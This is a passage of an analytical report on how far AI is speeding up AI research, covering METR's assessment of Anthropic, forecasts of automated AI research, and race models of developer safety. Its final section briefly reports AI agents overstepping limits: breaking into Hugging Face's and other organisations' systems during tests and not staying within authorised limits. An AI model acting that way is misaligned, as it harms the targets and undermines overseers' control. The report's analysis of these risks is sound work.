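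In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier company estimate of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the estimate means that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking time. The article called a gain that large very unlikely. People who give such estimates may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or of work they would never have done without it.

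The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled productivity per researcher, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about his assumptions, and AI agents often write longer programs than people do.

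### How far to trust the estimate

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published version omits estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It added that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them.

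Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable if improvements at one company can strengthen the loops at others, as in Burtsev's model. But it also gives Anthropic a permanent reason to withhold the evidence outsiders most need. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

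METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. These are reasons for caution, but METR's researchers had not expected to find a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for one.

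The benchmark result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The data may understate how quickly Anthropic was improving before October 2025, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the first is right, the acceleration is smaller than it seems. For example, a hypothetical company that now gains 19 points a year would appear to be improving 1.9 times as fast as before if the data showed an earlier gain of 10 points a year, but only 1.4 times as fast if the true earlier gain was 13.6.

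The pattern also depends on models that the public can't use. These models make it harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue this from the released models alone. The difference matters for the loop because a lasting increase in pace needs a continuing cause, while a single jump might come from one good idea. Still, a year is a short time in which to tell the two apart.

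Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to other work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks and not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Much of AI research is messy. If AI gets better at the tasks in the index but not at choosing research questions, scores can rise quickly while the feedback loop between AI and AI research strengthens only a little. METR also considered that it might be underestimating the acceleration, since its index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects and some growth rates had recently risen again.

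Other causes could explain part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments or discover a better training method. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by the arrival of reasoning models. A new method can therefore speed up progress across the field even when people, rather than AI, discover it.

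Lorica still considers the central finding significant, and that seems right, because it would take several errors in the same direction to remove the acceleration entirely. But METR's result and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues are compatible, since a loop below the threshold can still double the pace of research. Showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold would require evidence that each new generation of AI adds enough to research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

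### What the companies measure and where they set their limits

Anthropic's evidence on how much AI speeds up its research was weak at the start of 2026 but has since improved. Its February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey supporting the conclusion was small and coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work.

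Anthropic went further in its August Risk Report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, after seeing a private version, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Later estimates of the speedup were higher.

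| Document | Estimate or warning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times as fast |
| Anthropic's amended share-offering filing, autumn 2026 | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
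| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9 times as fast on benchmarks, about twice as fast overall |

METR's figure is higher than the Haiku system card's because METR included newer, unreleased models, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's research sped up from 1.5 to 1.9 times its old pace within a few weeks. The filing is consistent with both system cards, since a company at 1.5 or 1.7 times its old pace could soon reach twice its old pace.

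Whether Anthropic has already crossed its threshold depends on how the speedup is measured. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, described dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, in one year. METR also found two years of progress in one, but it used 2024–2025 as the baseline and measured progress by benchmark scores, whereas the 2025 policy used effective compute. The August report instead compared research with AI to research without it. On METR's central figures, the extra help from AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would still be less than double.

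Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

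OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is rated "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is rated "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

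A High rating under that definition therefore measures how much AI helps researchers, and a company could reach it even if its feedback loop were well below the self-sustaining threshold. The Critical rating is closer to what the argument for catastrophe this decade requires. But even progress at five times the 2024 pace could slow if further improvements became harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

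## When forecasters expect AI research to run without people

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project announced that they now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By August 2026, the group's forecasts were later than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Eli Lifland thought the chance would reach 50% around 2030, according to a post of his that Mowshowitz copied on thezvi.

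Lifland and colleagues now all think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. Since the two forecasts are so close, the forecasters must expect an SAR to lead to that broader system within months in many cases.

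### How the November update gets its dates

The update starts from METR's figures, which imply that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then use six methods to estimate when an SAR will arrive.

| Method | Date for an SAR | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating research judgement | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up further |
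| Extrapolating labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff report their own gains accurately |
| Extrapolating automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its own work are sound |
| Extrapolating uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the one before |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the loop |
| Filtering the group's earlier model | February 2027 | The model's structure is right |

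The group uses "research taste" to mean judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, the main thing that people still do better than AI. The extrapolation of research taste compares AI with human researchers and assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace until it is good enough to replace them. The resulting date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its settings.

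Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a company's staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used it in August to forecast an easier milestone, the "automated coder", which exists once a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that the extra output due to AI, or uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

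months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled coders' output, that an automated coder would multiply it by 20, and that the extra output from AI doubled every five months. The extra output therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times what coders produce without AI. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If he had estimated the present uplift at 1.2 instead of 2, the date would have been May 2029. If he had kept the uplift at 2 but used a doubling time of ten months, it would have been early 2030. The forecast depends more on how fast AI's help is growing than on how much AI helps today, and the growth rate is harder to measure.

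The November version extrapolates from Anthropic staff's reports of uplift to estimate when uplift will reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Lifland and colleagues warn that these reports may be too optimistic, but they add that uplift may grow faster than exponentially.

The forecasters extrapolated automation levels from a graph in which Anthropic rated how much of its research AI carries out at each degree of independence. Neither this method nor the labour-uplift method accounts for the possibility that automation speeds up further automation, which would make the dates earlier.

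The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point on the index now raises research productivity by a larger factor than earlier points did, and they extend that increase in a straight line. This gives a forecast of December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, or July 2027 if all meaningful speed-up from AI has come in the past year. If the contribution per point is rising, it could also pass the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated a self-sustaining loop would need.

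Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without more chips. Many sceptics dispute that condition, so the result isn't evidence against their view.

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how hard research is and how much AI helps. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and the median SAR date in these was February 2027. When they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that reach 1.7.

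Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods behind them aren't independent, because METR's assessment, the staff reports and the automation ratings all concern Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent year was unusual, or its staff overrate their AI, most of the dates are too early.

### What the August forecast missed

Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. A result like this could be chance, but it is also evidence that the model was wrong.

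To take invented odds, suppose someone was 80% confident in the model in August, and thought that if it was seriously flawed, so large an acceleration had a 30% chance. Once the acceleration appears, Bayes' rule lowers confidence in the model to about 35%. (The sound model gets 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and the flawed one 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and 0.032 is 35% of the total.)

Filtering doesn't solve this problem. Fewer than 40 out of 1,000 of Kokotajlo's simulated futures would remain, and they would be the ones with the most extreme assumptions. If one of those futures is close to the truth, February 2027 is a reasonable estimate. But if the forecast was wrong because the model left something out, the remaining futures leave it out too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. Progress was faster than they expected, which is a reason to take early dates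 more seriously, but their error is also a reason to put wider margins around every date the model gives.

The measurement could also be wrong. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.06 times as fast as before at the low end and 1.4 times at the high end. AI would then be speeding up progress by about 1.2 times (1.3 ÷ 1.06) at the low end and 2.1 times (3 ÷ 1.4) at the high end. The lower figure would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

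### What other forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also changed his mind in November. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. He was speaking for himself and assumed that developers don't slow down. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano attributes the change to AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and to the reports from METR and Anthropic, and admits that AI has moved much faster than he predicted.

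In a lecture the same month, Christiano (2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) said that no quantitative model or comparable set of past cases could give the probability of an AI takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion. His one in three, which he doesn't claim to have calculated, is likewise best read as the judgement of a well-informed person. He has seen much of the same evidence as the AI Futures Project, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm the project's dates.

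Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his more precise forecast that AI will by then be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

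Several of the longer forecasts predate METR's assessment. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many years. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had two relevant medians on 26 July.

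| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI is much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| OpenAI, target set in 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
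| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Ord, July 2026 | Transformative AI | Probably about a decade away |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

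OpenAI's date is a target, and a company can set a target without expecting to meet it. Some of the other differences come from how each forecast defines its milestone. A single occupation that AI couldn't do would delay the institute's milestone, even if AI had been running AI research for years. Assembling a model car takes robotic skills that AI research doesn't need.

The institute's experts also expect this milestone later than their dates suggest. They gave an 80% chance that most of them will agree before 2100 that it has been reached, and their 50% chance by 2050 assumes that this happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40%. Neither the panel nor Metaculus users knew of METR's November findings, so we can't use their forecasts to judge how many people disagree with those findings.

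The AI Futures Project expects AI research to run without people much sooner than most forecasters do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

### Why the dates differ

Some forecasters extend recent trends, while others start from how rarely a new technology transforms the world within a few years. Davidson's 2021 framework takes the second approach and puts the chance of AGI in the four years to 2030 at only about 1%. Extrapolation uses far more information about AI, but it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. For example, the length of the tasks AI can do grew while training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If developers run short of money or chips, growth in task length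 could slow even if the research gets no harder.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how much AI will speed up its own improvement. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve its own software fast enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months, with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects that once AI does all the research, progress will probably speed up a great deal, and that present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear quickly.

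Comparing their medians makes this disagreement look larger than it is. Erdil's median is 2040, but he still gives his fast scenario up to a one-in-five chance before 2030. The two men's estimates of that chance, which matter most for the risk of a catastrophe this decade, differ by a factor of three to five. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on more than he expected, including that the world needs a plan.

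Past data partly support each side. On the three measures where Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, two separate straight lines predicted results left out of the fit better than any other curve it tried. This pattern is consistent with a one-time increase in pace when reasoning models arrived. A loop that kept strengthening should bend the line upwards repeatedly, and METR's assessment may show the next bend.

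A forecaster can also doubt the acceleration and still expect powerful AI soon. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd judged in spring 2026 that it was too early to tell whether AI progress had sped up. He thought Anthropic might only be catching up with its rivals, or might have used an unusually large training run that it couldn't keep repeating. Yet he expected something like AGI and an intelligence explosion within three or four years if existing trends continued, and within one or two if they accelerated.

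Many of the shortest forecasts also assume that nobody slows down, so they are forecasts of what is technically possible rather than of what will happen. Suppose an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if work continues at full speed, and there is a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Two of the forecasters, Kokotajlo and Christiano, want such a pause.

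### The record of earlier forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated how much computing power AI would need by comparing it with biological systems such as the brain. Her forecast, known as "Bio Anchors", gave a median date of 2053 for AGI. In 2023 Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says even 2043 now looks rather late. Both forecasts may therefore have been too late, but this is still a judgement because neither date has passed.

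The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. After publishing *AI 2027*, Lifland put his median for AGI at 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted that full automation of coding would come three to five years later than its previous model had predicted. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding. Eleven months later, METR's result suggested that lowering this expectation had been a mistake.

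In April 2026 the forecasts began to shorten again. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had estimated earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year, both with an 80% success rate. With a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

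By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The November evidence moved his central estimate by years, but because his range already included early dates, it contradicted his August forecast less sharply than it contradicted the model's prediction about the pace of research.

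The group also tracks how quickly the world is following *AI 2027*. It estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's speed at the start of 2026 and 70–90% in August. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the help that AI gave researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. In November, the speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's figures. For the speed-up to go from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within months, it must be growing extremely fast or be very hard to measure, and probably both.

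Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the forecast precise enough to check, and argued that it was probably wrong.

After the blogger titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that models combined with intuition are better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of modelling, but a median is too unstable to plan around if it moves four years later and then more than four years earlier within 20 months.

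### The sceptics' best case

The strongest evidence against a 2027 date comes from the AI companies' own work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often their AI completes real tasks inside the company. The AI reached an 80% success rate only on tasks short enough for a person to finish in about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

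If AI improves exponentially, about five doublings would close the 33-fold gap. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, task length would reach a full working day in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubled every year. Naam's stronger argument is therefore about growth. He found that between June and October, the length of work tasks that OpenAI's AI could reliably do grew much more slowly than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

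METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures assume specialists, this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Workers also tend to give AI harder tasks as it improves, which lowers its measured success rate even when it has become more useful. And an AI that succeeds half the time can still speed up research considerably if its failures are easy to spot.

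Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a smaller gap. At a 50% success rate, it puts the length of tasks that AI can do inside AI companies at between a third and a half of the length on METR's tests, and it finds no sign that the gap is growing quickly. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the length is about 20 times that on METR's tests. The same AI can therefore do easy-to-check tasks 40 to 60 times as long as those it can do in a company's daily work. The author had expected easy tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, so he too was surprised by how much the kind of task matters.

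This difference helps explain how METR and Naam can both be right, since METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. An SAR would also have to choose what to study. If that is the bottleneck, extrapolating from well-specified tasks will keep giving dates that are too early.

The best evidence against the sceptics would be new figures from OpenAI and Google showing that the length of real tasks AI completes reliably doubles every few months. Sustained acceleration at companies other than Anthropic would also count, since it would be hard to explain as one company catching up. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If AI is running AI research by then, he will have been much too cautious. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote on thezvi that he would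 be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down.

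## How competition affects the care developers take

More developers could raise the yearly risk even if they add little to the chance that somebody succeeds, because competition may make developers less careful. Each success would then be more likely to end in catastrophe, and that probability is the last of the three numbers in the hazard formula. Two theories explain how this could happen. In one, developers knowingly give up safety to win a race. In the other, they all want the best for everyone but disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic developer goes ahead.

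### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

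A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by giving up a tenth of its precautions. If µ is 10, even giving up all of them seldom helps.

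Suppose there are five teams, µ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how skilled any team is. All five start with a safety level of 50%. A team that lowers its level to 49% raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But the one in five chance of winning it already had is now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so all the teams keep cutting their precautions until they reach 20%, where the gain and the loss are both 0.002.

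Two teams would stop at 50%, because each has a one in two chance of winning and the cost there is already 0.005. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. With n teams, the general result is

chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. The number of teams and their enmity appear only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Knowing how many developers there are is therefore little help without knowing how much they mind losing.

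Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when each knows every team's skill. The table applies their formulas to a fierce race (µ = 1, e = 1) and a milder one (µ = 4, e = 0.5).

| Race | Whose skill a team knows | Disaster with 2 teams | With 5 teams | With 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce | Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Fierce | Its own | 67% | 83% | 91% |
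| Fierce | Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Mild | Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Mild | Its own | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
| Mild | Everyone's | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Both races are safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

### When extra teams add no danger

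If skill matters enough, more teams can compete without reducing their precautions. In the mild race where no team knows its own or any other team's skill, all teams take full precautions as long as there are no more than eight.

When each team knows only its own skill, a few extra teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In the mild race, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to about 3.1% with three or four, but then rises to 12.5% with seven and 34% with ten.

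When every team's skill is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second-placed team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A newcomer that stays behind second place therefore doesn't affect the leader's safety level. In this version of the model, adding hundreds of small groups would not make the leading companies less careful, though adding one company close to the front could.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a hated rival. Developers who expect a disaster to kill everyone, including them, have much more reason to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

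Teams in this model choose their safety level once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can be stable.

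For example, suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety knowledge would make them grow by 5%. If racing carries more than a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, both firms do better by holding back together, though each may still be tempted to cheat. In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier, even though the firms care only about profit.

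Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model can use information only to judge when cutting corners is worthwhile, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can also use it to respond to a rival that speeds up. Since AI companies can respond to each other, secrecy about models such as Anthropic's three unreleased ones probably makes restraint harder.

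*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three companies. In the model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Without such a rule, they move faster because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds and wants to beat the others to market. If one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

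The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The calculation therefore can't show that competition makes real companies race. If it does, the calculation implies that each company would race harder as more joined, as long as the total danger at a given pace didn't depend on the number of companies. If every company instead added its own danger, each might slow down as others joined, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

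### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can cause a disaster even if they have no wish to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined N people who can each take an action that affects everyone. They all care about the common good, but each misjudges the value of the action by a random amount. A harmful action will happen if even one person believes it is beneficial. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for at least one successful attempt, except that p is now the chance that one person wrongly approves.

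Suppose launching an AI system would do harm equal to one standard deviation of developers' errors in judging its effects, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If these errors follow a bell curve, each developer has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the launch to be beneficial.

| Developers able to launch | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

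The curse is strongest when the decision is close. If the harm were three times as large, each developer would approve the launch only 0.13% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five did so would be 0.7%. An obviously disastrous launch is therefore unlikely unless some developer's judgement is very poor. But with AI, developers' errors in estimating the harm may be large compared with the harm itself, because well-informed people disagree widely about the danger.

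The calculation also assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, perhaps because they read the same research and use the same safety tests, the chance with five developers drops from 58% to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16% regardless of the number of developers.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position allow for it, even if they can't talk to each other. In one of their examples, four people should each act only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error in estimating it. In the table's example, this rule would cut the chance of a harmful launch by one of four developers from 50% to about 9%. The remedy works only for developers who want the best for everyone, because one who mainly wants to win has no reason to adopt it.

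The same problem can prevent a pause. If a pause needs the consent of all five developers, and each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the pause fails 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case combines both theories, because fear of a rival made sharing the idea look beneficial.

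*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is fair for most new ideas, where one dissenter can do a lot of good and others can correct mistakes. It is weaker for existential catastrophes, because no historical record could include one.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

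In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles the behavior of the leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, whose safety level depends on its lead when it can see its rivals' skill.

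The new policy is good evidence that Anthropic considers its rivals when deciding how careful to be, but not that the number of rivals matters, because one close competitor would have the same effect. A company might also blame its competitors for a change it wanted to make anyway.

The summer's events fit the model less well. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

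In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents involving its agents, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses show that competition does not prevent every delay. But most of them were short, and they followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits, new laws or worse attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic also had trouble at about the same time, and a company loses less ground by pausing when its main rival pauses too. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company would have paused for longer without competitors.

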